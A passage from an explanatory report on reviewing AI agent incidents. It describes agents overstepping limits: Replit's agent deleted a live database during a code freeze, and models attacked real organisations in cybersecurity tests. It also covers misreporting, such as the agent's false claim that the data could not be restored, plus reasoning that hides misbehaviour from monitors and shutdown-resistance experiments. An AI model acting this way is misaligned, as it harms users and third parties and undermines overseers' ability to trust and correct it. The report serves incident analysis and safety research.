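The post is also oddly selective about whom it spares from blame. Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or data, but this assurance doesn't cover the organisations its customers' models attacked. The post's most direct criticism is of the victim, whose website it says "lacked several common security practices".

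Anthropic's July report doesn't mention that Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which can involve thousands of simulations. If AI developers set those deadlines so they can release models on schedule, they helped create conditions in which a supplier might rush its checks. Irregular doesn't say who sets the deadlines or whether they mattered here. A supplier may well hesitate to tell its most important customers that their deadlines are too short.

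Anthropic's report is better than Irregular's in most of these respects. It gives dates, numbers and a description of each incident, and Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* calls it a good disclosure by the industry's ordinary standards. But like Irregular's, it doesn't name an owner for any of its fixes.

### What a joint postmortem needs

Anthropic says it worked with Irregular on its review, but the two companies published separate accounts that don't quite agree. According to Anthropic, each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single scenario and that the later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Irregular may mean only the shared name, but readers can't tell. In a joint postmortem, the companies would write one account and either settle such differences or record them as unresolved.

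The companies would start with a shared timeline. The published accounts cover the three weeks after 23 July fairly well but very little of the months before. None gives the date on which the machines first had internet access, or what each company believed about the set-up at that point. The model in the January incident used the same route to the internet as the internal research model later did, so that route was open for months. A good timeline would record what each company knew at each stage, because the open connection looks obvious in hindsight.

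The companies would also have to pool their evidence. Anthropic has the transcripts of its own models, Irregular can review the logs of its test environments, and each injured organisation has whatever its own systems recorded. In this case, no company had all the evidence. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers attacked the website with the shared name, and Anthropic found user accounts there that it suspects other AI agents had left behind. The website's owner can't learn how many times AI models broke in unless all those customers contribute their records. Irregular suggests that companies agree before an incident on how to share transcripts.

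Someone then has to coordinate the work. Slides that a Google engineer presented at the SRE MUC Meetup (2023) recommend that a postmortem have one owner, ideally a single person, who gathers contributions from the other teams, including the one that suffered the impact. Each fix needs an owner too. Between companies, it would also help to have somebody on the other side confirm that the work is done, since neither can give the other's staff orders. The work might be divided like this:

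| Fix | Owner | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before every run that the machines can't reach the internet | Irregular | Anthropic |
| Recheck invented names before every run | Irregular | Anthropic |
| Tell the model what is off limits | Anthropic | Irregular |
| Stop a run automatically if the model leaves the permitted area | Irregular | Anthropic |
| Set deadlines that leave time for these checks | Anthropic | Irregular |

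All but the last resemble changes that one or both companies have proposed. In its August post, Anthropic asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices, and it follows them itself. That's a reasonable demand from a customer, but a customer who writes the list alone is unlikely to include its own deadlines, which is one reason to write it together.

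The injured organisations should be able to correct the timeline, describe their losses, say what they need and comment on the fixes, anonymously if they prefer. They shouldn't have to assume that everyone acted reasonably, and nobody should ask them to waive a claim in return for seeing the findings. Some will refuse to take part, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, and the companies may want to withhold details of an unreleased model. But even a short reply from the website's owner would have given Irregular a chance to reconsider its remark about the site's security.

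Most of this has to be in a contract before the incident, because afterwards each company's lawyers have reasons to limit what it says, such as keeping some documents privileged. The contract should cover how quickly the companies notify each other, which records they keep and share, and when they stop testing. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that organisations check whether their agreements require notice of an incident that reaches them from a vendor, even one they have no relationship with. The website's owner may have had no agreement with anyone involved, in which case it would be protected only if Anthropic and Irregular had promised each other to notify third parties.

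The two companies could go further and release each other from claims over good-faith mistakes, as the members of a construction alliance do. A company may take less care if its partner can't sue it, but sharing the losses would still give both some reason to be careful. They would also need insurance or money set aside to compensate outsiders, as a launch company does, because the website's owner never agreed to these terms.

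## Causes and contributing factors

Companies that write a joint postmortem can agree on the whole timeline and still disagree about what caused the incident. Often they are looking for a root cause, the one factor that an investigation treats as most basic. Naming a root cause implies that the events form a chain with a starting point, and that a repair there will prevent a repeat. Many safety researchers reject this model. A deletion at Replit in July 2025 is a good case for comparing it with their alternatives.

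### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody could change anything, but the agent deleted the app's production (live) database. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

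The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it anyway, according to Fortune (2025). When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked because a database query came back empty. Like the "confession" at PocketOS, this account is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

### Five whys

In the five whys method, which Toyota made famous, a reviewer asks why a problem occurred, then asks why about the answer, and continues for about five rounds. It's quick, needs little training and pushes people past their first answer. For Replit, it might go like this:

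1. Why did the live data disappear? The agent ran a command that deleted it.
2. Why did the agent run the command? A query had come back empty, and the agent apparently treated this as a fault to repair.
3. Why didn't it stop and ask? Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and the model didn't follow it.
4. Why was the freeze only an instruction? Replit gave its customers no way to enforce one.
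5. Why not? Lemkin had no way of knowing, and Replit didn't explain it when it announced its repairs.

The reviewer has to stop there because there is no more information. Replit might have had a deeper reason, such as a deadline, and the deadline would have had a reason too. A chain of causes has no natural end, so the choice of five steps is arbitrary.

A worse problem is that each question has several true answers and the method keeps only one. Suppose the reviewer asks in the second round why an agent doing development work could delete live data. The answer is that Replit's apps used the same database for development and live data, which suggests a repair that the first chain misses. Explaining the false claim that the data was gone would require a third chain, about what the agent knew of Replit's restore feature.

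People who investigate an incident by repeatedly asking why tend to stop when the answer makes someone else responsible. Lemkin's chain of questions ends at Replit. Replit could have stopped at the model, the model's developer could have stopped at the shared database, and an unsympathetic reader could have stopped at Lemkin, for putting real records into an experiment. A reviewer can reduce this problem by writing down every answer in each round, but this produces a branching diagram of contributing factors with no single root cause.

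### The case against a root cause

*How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) sets out the best-known argument against root causes in 18 short points. Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, started from the observation that dangerous systems have many defences, so one fault seldom gets through them all. A disaster requires a combination of small faults, each necessary but not sufficient by itself, such as the broad token, the missing delay and the agent's mistake at PocketOS. Because each fault is harmless alone, people regard it as minor and leave it in place.

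Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and says the habit comes from a social need to blame something specific. *The imperfections of accident analysis* (Hollnagel and Macleod, 2019) similarly describes finding a cause as a psychological and social process that can never be completely free of bias. Allspaw, who wrote Etsy's account of blameless postmortems, gives more everyday reasons for the habit in *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012): engineers find failure uncomfortable and want the investigation over, and in hindsight the cause looks simple.

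The cause people choose also determines what they change. Thomas (2015), in slides for a course on accident prevention, asks students what they and the manufacturer would change if the students blamed a baggage handler for an accident. Someone who blames the handler will probably retrain the handler and leave the equipment as it is. Thomas compares repeated fixes of this kind to whack-a-mole.

A reviewer who followed Cook would ask which flaws at Replit had been there all along and what had kept them harmless. Lemkin's app had a shared database from the start, and it caused him no trouble for eight days. Cook also regards every action people take at work as a gamble, and says others call it a blunder only if it fails. The agent had presumably changed the database many times over those eight days without asking, and Lemkin had been glad of the speed. A reviewer who read only the record of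 the ninth day would miss this.

When thousands of people use copies of one software product, blocking the exact path of the last accident is well worth doing. Cook expects little from such repairs because he thinks a system's hidden flaws keep changing, making an identical accident extremely unlikely. That may be true of an operating theatre, but it goes too far for software. Replit gave many customers the same arrangement of agent and database, and at the Microsoft email service mentioned earlier, recurring incidents usually came back within days.

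Reviewers can accept Cook's argument and still put more effort into some factors than others. It's reasonable to start with the change that prevents the most harm for the resources it takes. But this is a judgement about what to repair first, and calling the chosen factor the "root cause" makes it sound like a discovery about the accident. The label also gives everyone else a reason to stop looking at their own part.

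### Barriers that share a weakness

In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are slips made at the time, and others are latent failures that designers and managers created long before. *Accident investigation*, from the British safety regulator HSE, gives the example of someone deciding to put two similar controls close together. Much later, an operator reaches for one without looking and activates the other.

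A reviewer using this model would list the barriers between an agent and the harm, then check whether they could all fail for the same reason. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters among the instructions that the agent disregarded. Together they made up only one barrier, because each was text that the same language model had to follow, and a twelfth warning would not have added another. Similarly, a second company's check adds nothing if it relies on the same wrong description as the first.

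A database permission works whether or not the model follows instructions, but Replit had no such barrier where it was needed. Its rollback feature did restore an earlier version, although SaaStr says the agent's false claim nearly kept Lemkin from using it.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accident models based on chains and barriers leave out accidents in which every part works as designed. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a manager, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a "process model", which is its picture of the process's current state. Losses occur when the controls don't keep the system within its safety constraints, often because a controller's process model is wrong.

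*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyzes a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, which trapped the gas. The reactor exploded even though all the protective devices had worked as designed.

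The operators had kept adding heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed the catalyst couldn't react with the liquid. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. An integrator that moves its agent to a newer model and relies on the old model's safety tests takes a similar risk.

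CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents with this model. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply its first steps to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway. The investigator names the hazard (aircraft on the wrong runway), states the constraint that should have prevented it, and looks for inadequate controls, beginning with the physical process. The analysis then moves up through operators and managers to regulators. At each level the investigator asks, as Allspaw does, why people's decisions made sense to them, but extends the question to people who weren't directly operating the system.

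In the Replit incident, the constraint would be that an agent doing development work must not alter live data. Lemkin was one of the controllers, and he misunderstood the system. SaaStr says it never occurred to them that the preview version and the live app shared a single database. He could control the agent only by typing instructions, and he didn't learn that it had ignored one until after the damage. The agent was also a controller. Its feedback was an empty query result, and it may have had no way to tell whether the database was broken, empty or live. One level up, the investigator would interview Replit's designers about how they expected customers to stop an agent.

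CAST takes much more work than five whys, and there is little evidence on whether the extra work prevents more accidents. Leveson says that very few scientific studies have compared her methods with the process industry's usual one. The best study she cites, at a fertiliser plant, tested a related method for predicting hazards rather than CAST. Her analysis of the Moerdijk accident also relied on another organisation's report, so she could only guess at some of the managers' reasons.

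### Three classes of factor

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next:

- Training data and feedback. If people give better ratings to answers that agree with them, the model can learn to flatter.
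- Learning methods, the techniques that turn data and feedback into changes in the model. They can reinforce a goal nobody wanted or make the model lose something it had learned.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions. It can leave out something important or encourage bad behaviour by accident.
- Scaffolding, which is roughly the harness. In one example, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages.

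Contextual factors are specific to the task at hand. The task may be vague, rushed or in conflict with other instructions. A tool may be broken, unavailable or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing, false or out of date. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that usually gives good advice because it can look up a customer's orders. When a limit on lookups blocks it, it gives generic advice instead, though the agent itself has not changed.

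Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent does, and the framework sorts them by stage. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or not realise that a subscription means charging the customer every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision), or leave out the code that handles errors (execution).

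Cognitive errors immediately precede the harm, but Ezell and colleagues say the other two classes of factors cause them. They also accept that the classes overlap. For example, a badly chosen training reward could count as a system factor or as a poor description of the task. They advise analysts to put it in whichever class leads to a useful fix.

The main gap in Ezell and colleagues' three classes of factors is that they have no obvious place for organisational causes, such as a deadline, a budget or a manager who ignored a warning. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has four levels, two of which cover supervision and the wider organisation. A reviewer can fill the gap by following Leveson's practice of asking, for each factor, why the company allowed it.

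### The factors at Replit

The table applies the framework to the deletion. Each cause is marked "known" or "potential", as in another scheme for classifying AI failures by Sidhu and colleagues, because much of the evidence isn't public. A cause is "known" if Lemkin's account or Replit's statements support it.

| Factor | What may have contributed | Status | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
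| Training data, feedback and learning methods | The model tended to act when it should have asked, and to answer confidently without checking | Potential | Model developer |
| System prompt | It didn't cover freezes or surprising results | Potential | Replit |
| Scaffolding | It passed on a destructive command during a freeze | Known | Replit |
| Task | Lemkin wanted to keep asking questions during the freeze, but the agent could make changes in any conversation | Known | Replit; Lemkin, by pausing |
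| Tools | The agent could alter live data while doing development work | Known | Replit; Lemkin, by using invented records |
| Information | The agent couldn't read Replit's documentation about restoring data | Known | Replit |
| Observation | The agent missed signs that the database was live | Potential | Nobody directly |
| Understanding | It treated an empty result as a fault | Potential | Nobody directly |
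| Decision | It ran the command without permission | Known | Nobody directly |
| Execution | Nothing obvious, since the command seems to have worked as written | None found | Nobody |

The agent's false claim about restoring the data needs its own entry. It was an error of understanding. The missing documentation is a known factor, and training is a potential one. Lemkin could have checked the claim, because Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted in The Stack (2025), says that a rollback also reverses database changes. But he had just lost his data and was talking to what looked like the product's own expert.

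Replit could change most of the known factors, but that doesn't prove it was mostly to blame, because its part is easier to see from outside than the model's training. Testing the potential factors would require records that only Replit and the model developer could supply. Lemkin had options too, but they were less obvious then than they look now. Replit's website called the service "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, so a customer could reasonably have assumed that it kept live data separate.

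### "The model made a mistake"

A postmortem that ends with "the model made a mistake" stops at a cognitive error, which nobody can repair directly. "Engineer error" in the case of Phil at Etsy is the same kind of finding. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, warns that big psychological labels can give an illusion of understanding while hiding more than they explain. "Panicked" is one of these labels, and it doesn't identify anything Replit could change.

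The finding also doesn't explain the timing. Presumably the same model was running on the eighth day, when it left the database in place, so the reviewer needs to know what was different on the ninth.

HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit*, a guide for the oil and gas industry, recommends that findings state what a person did and why, for example that an operator opened the wrong valve because it was next to the correct one and the same colour. In another example, a worker put his hand into a running pipe cutter because he believed that lifting the guard would cut the power. A second finding is that the company had bought a machine without that safety feature because it had no policy requiring it.

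A similar finding for Replit could read, "The agent deleted live records while responding to an empty query result. It could do so because the development tools connected to the live database and the harness didn't block the command." Reviewers would still have to confirm that the empty result triggered the deletion. A second finding would explain why Replit built the product that way.

Sometimes the model is the factor most worth changing. If it deletes things without permission in many products, each integrator can add its own barrier, but only the developer can make the model attempt fewer deletions. One incident can't establish such a pattern. A few days after the Replit deletion, Vanlightly came across a user whose files Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted. This suggests the problem wasn't peculiar to Replit, but two anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a rate. To make "the model made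 a mistake" a useful finding, the developer would have to turn it into testable questions, such as how often the model deletes data after an empty result and whether a newer version does so less often.

### When to fix the prompt

"Fix the prompt" at least proposes a change, and it's attractive because an integrator can make that change in minutes without asking anyone else. But Lemkin had already given the model instructions in capital letters, and they didn't work. A line in the system prompt might carry more weight than a customer's message, but it still works only if the model follows it.

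Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers run 100,000 sessions a year and the agent tries to delete live data in 100 of them. If a new line in the prompt prevents 90 of these attempts, 10 deletions a year remain. If the agent has no permission to write to the live database, all 100 attempts fail, even with the old prompt. The new line is still worth adding because it would save customers some trouble in their development databases.

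Changing the prompt is the right fix when the prompt caused the incident. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, its maker, xAI, said that somebody had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Removing that instruction was the obvious repair, though a review should also ask how the change got through. Correcting the false claim about internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests is also a real repair, even if the tests need a technical block as well.

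Prompts are the right place to settle matters that permissions can't, such as whether "clean up" means archive or delete, or when a request is unclear enough that the agent should ask about it. But a prompt shouldn't be the only protection where an occasional lapse would be intolerable, such as when one ignored instruction could destroy something irreplaceable.

### What Replit repaired

Two days after Lemkin's posts about the deletion, on 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically. NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised staging environments (test copies of an app), a mode for planning without changing code, a refund for Lemkin and a postmortem. He pointed out that customers could already restore a backup with one click.

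Separating the databases addresses the tools factor. It was the best of the repairs because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or the customer's vigilance. The change took a while to reach everyone. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the new arrangement as a beta. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a customer reports that a database full of live data is now labelled "Development Database" and that they can't see a production database. Another user replies that only the display has changed so far, and that Replit is working on moving existing apps.

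According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database, and for most apps it can only read a copy. But it can still delete a table or column from the development database, and Replit applies such changes to the production database when the customer publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could destroy data, lets the customer test them on a copy and waits for approval. That's much safer than before, though it again relies on somebody reading what they approve. Also, when customers duplicated some older apps, both versions used the same database. Replit didn't shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

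The information factor was quicker to fix. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, announced that the agent could now consult Replit's documentation. This makes a false answer about restoring data less likely, but the agent could still answer without checking the documentation. The restore button protects better because it works whatever the agent says.

Planning mode addresses the task factor because a customer can discuss the app without allowing the agent to change it. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. If a customer switches back to normal mode to fix one small thing, the agent can change the app again. A real freeze would have to block changes in every mode until somebody lifted it.

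None of these repairs changed the model, which is defensible because Replit could act on the other factors within days. But its announcement gave no sign that it had told the model developer about the incident, and without a report the developer couldn't check whether other customers had the same problem.

The announcement also left out the organisational causes. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, another forum thread, a customer asks how to avoid overwriting live data, and a reply explains that Replit doesn't directly allow separate databases. So at least some users knew about the weakness while it still existed. The postmortem Masad promised would need to establish whether anyone at Replit read such questions, and what seemed more urgent than fixing the problem.

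## Evidence when the actor is a model

Four of the factors in the Replit deletion are still only "potential", including whether the agent mistook an empty query result for a fault. At Etsy, the facilitator cleared up a similar question by asking Phil to go back over what he had done. A reviewer can question an agent too, but its answer is weaker evidence than Phil's. With the right records, though, a reviewer can rerun a model many times from nearly the same situation and change a detail in some of the runs to see whether its behavior changes, which would have been impossible with Phil.

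### Asking the agent what happened

Unlike Phil, an agent answers with a new text and not a memory. At Replit, one such text wrongly ruled out recovering the data.

A model's account of its own actions can still be useful. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model continuing the same conversation can draw on the internal computations behind its earlier output, including any it never put into words, while someone reading the transcript cannot. They had not yet tested how much this improves the model's account.

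The framing of a question also affects the answer. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack during Irregular's tests, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if promised that no outside observer would see its reply. People often speak more freely in confidence too, but with a model it's hard to know whether the private answer is more accurate or just reflects the change in wording.

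A model's answers may also not match what it did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get a harmful change accepted into a software project maintained by a real person, whom it had described as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that description was an honest mistake.

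They cut the transcript just before the harmful change and had it summarized, as the harness normally does during long tasks. They then edited versions of the summary to add facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

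With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. With sixteen, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. An investigator who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that it knew not to attack and wouldn't do it again.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

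Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so this text was at least written at the time of the event. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the output.

A common test uses multiple-choice questions. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

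Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did.

The method is less precise than the decimals suggest. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A cruder keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. So a reviewer who has only the agent's messages to the user, as most operators do, lacks the more informative text.

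Suppose the surveyors' folder did contain the old note reading "Everything in here can go", but the agent's reasoning never mentions it. Given these figures, the surveyors couldn't rule out that the note had influenced the deletion. A mention of the note in the reasoning would be better evidence, though they would still want to test it.

Exam questions are in one respect a harsh test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, because the model can often answer them without writing out any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that some reasoning is "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

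Models need to write out less of their reasoning than they used to. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Ezell and colleagues note that penalising a model for what appears in its visible reasoning can also teach it to conceal the behaviour.

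Reviewers should still read the model's reasoning whenever it is available. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes how monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for AISI in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) and concluded that the reasoning is currently the most informative signal available, though it probably won't last.

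Even complete and readable reasoning can mislead a reviewer, because the reasoning may be bad. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification like this one, all of which pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. In the Irregular incident, similar reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the attack.

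As a simple check, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the Irregular incident, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. This is a good way to find out how the evidence looked before the model had committed to a plan, and it requires few resources.

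### Records, and who keeps them

None of these checks is possible without records, which are scattered among the same companies as the causes.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the model received, wrote and did, in order | Integrator, and the model developer for as long as it stores the text |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a re-run uses the same model | Model developer, integrator |
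| System prompt | Whether the standing instructions were missing, wrong or in conflict | Integrator |
| Harness code | What the harness blocked, and what it left out of the model's view | Integrator |
| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and who allowed it | Operator, infrastructure supplier |
| Tool logs | What happened outside the conversation | Infrastructure supplier, operator |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Model developer |

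Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks. The report would give the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. Companies would keep the full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. They would also keep a log of changes to each model version, and records of how the agent got access to each tool and the tool's state before and after.

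How long to keep all this is harder to settle. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend if an investigation begins, and longer storage where an agent makes financial decisions or uses people's accounts. When they wrote, in May 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' text for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy breach. An accident isn't a policy breach, so the 30-day limit would presumably apply. In the surveyors' case, the homeowner's hearing is a month away. If nobody tries to open the missing folder until then, the developer's copy of the transcript may already be gone.

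Anthropic found the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6 in August, and only because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company that deletes its records after a month couldn't run a search like this.

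There are also strong reasons to delete records. A transcript from the surveyors' agent would contain whatever the agent read on the drive, including clients' addresses and details of their boundary disputes. Those clients never agreed to let an AI company store this information for two years, and any stored copy can leak. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

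But this objection applies mainly to the content. The model version, settings, permissions and times reveal little about anyone and take up little space, so there is little reason not to keep them for years. An operator can also keep its own copy of the transcript, so that another company doesn't hold a client's details for longer than necessary. It would have to set this up before the incident, because the harness may not save transcripts by default.

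Trade secrecy mostly concerns the system prompt, harness code and training records. The usual answer is to limit who sees them. For the AISI incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. METR also received access. Limited access helps investigators, but Ezell and colleagues warn that nobody else can check the findings unless the investigators publish part of the evidence. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript from the Irregular incident.

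### How many re-runs are enough

A transcript covers one run, which may not be typical. Anthropic's internal research model seemed to show good judgement when it broke off its attack during Irregular's tests. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Without those re-runs, investigators might have counted the model's restraint as a safeguard that worked.

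How many re-runs a reviewer needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability p each time it faces the same situation, and the runs are independent. It avoids the mistake in one run with probability 1 − p, and in all of n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the probability of seeing the mistake at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model makes the mistake in 1% of runs, a reviewer has only a 63% chance of seeing it in 100 runs. A 95% chance requires 299 runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05.

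| How often the mistake occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 23,500 | About 70,400 |

The last row uses the overall rate of unauthorised access in Anthropic's first search. The row above it uses the rate from the invented service, where an agent tried to delete live data in 100 of 100,000 sessions. An engineer who tried the old prompt a few dozen times would probably see nothing wrong.

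The same formula can be used to estimate how high the failure rate might be despite a clean set of runs. If a model makes no mistakes in 100 runs, the reviewer can solve (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 to find the highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time, which is 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a close approximation. At a rate of 2.95%, 100,000 sessions would produce nearly 3,000 failures on average.

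The number of runs matters most when a company wants to show that a fix works. Suppose a mistake occurred in 2% of runs before the fix and in none of 100 runs after it. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of 100 clean runs would still be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Reviewers can make a rare failure easier to study by starting the re-run just before it. Unauthorised access was extremely rare in Anthropic's first search, but in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first rate reflects both how often a model got into such a situation and what it did there, while the second reflects only what it did there. Closing the internet connection reduces the first rate, but reducing the second requires better training.

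A re-run, however, never exactly reproduces the original situation. Nobody can let the model attack a real person again, so a simulator supplies the replies, and some models detect this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their re-runs because it identified the simulation too often for the results to mean much. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier models partly because it more often noted that someone might be testing its alignment. Anthropic had a similar problem. Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

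Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is in one, because Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated. That seems right, but good behaviour in a simulation is less reassuring. More runs will not change that, because the formula holds only if the test situation matches the real one.

### Swapping the model or the instruction

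In Reason's substitution test, a reviewer considers whether a comparable person in the same position would have made the same mistake. The reviewer has to imagine the answer for a person, but can test a model's mistake by running another model in the same harness, with the same task and permissions, and counting how often it does the same thing.

AISI had run the cybertesting exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these occurred in Mythos 5's 43 runs. If both counts cover the same runs, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% (one run in 79) for the other models combined. A gap that wide would be very unlikely if all the models behaved alike. Mythos 5 therefore fails the substitution test, and a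 reviewer should examine its training as well as AISI's decision to leave the internet connection on.

Re-runs by Järviniemi and colleagues complicate this. When the researchers gave seven models the edited summaries, six frequently attacked even though, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Other models had seldom started an attack in AISI's exercise, perhaps because each had to come up with it by itself. In the re-runs, each model took over a job in which the attack was about to begin.

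Passing the test shouldn't excuse a model the way it excuses a person. When six models from two companies make the same mistake, their developers may have trained them in similar ways, and the training could be at fault in every case. The reviewer still learns that replacing one model with another won't solve the problem.

The other kind of substitution keeps the model and changes the instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) used it in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* to find out why models sometimes seemed to resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown command to finish a series of maths problems. One possible explanation was that the models valued their own survival.

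Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model ran a command to fetch each new problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
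|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Explicit statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

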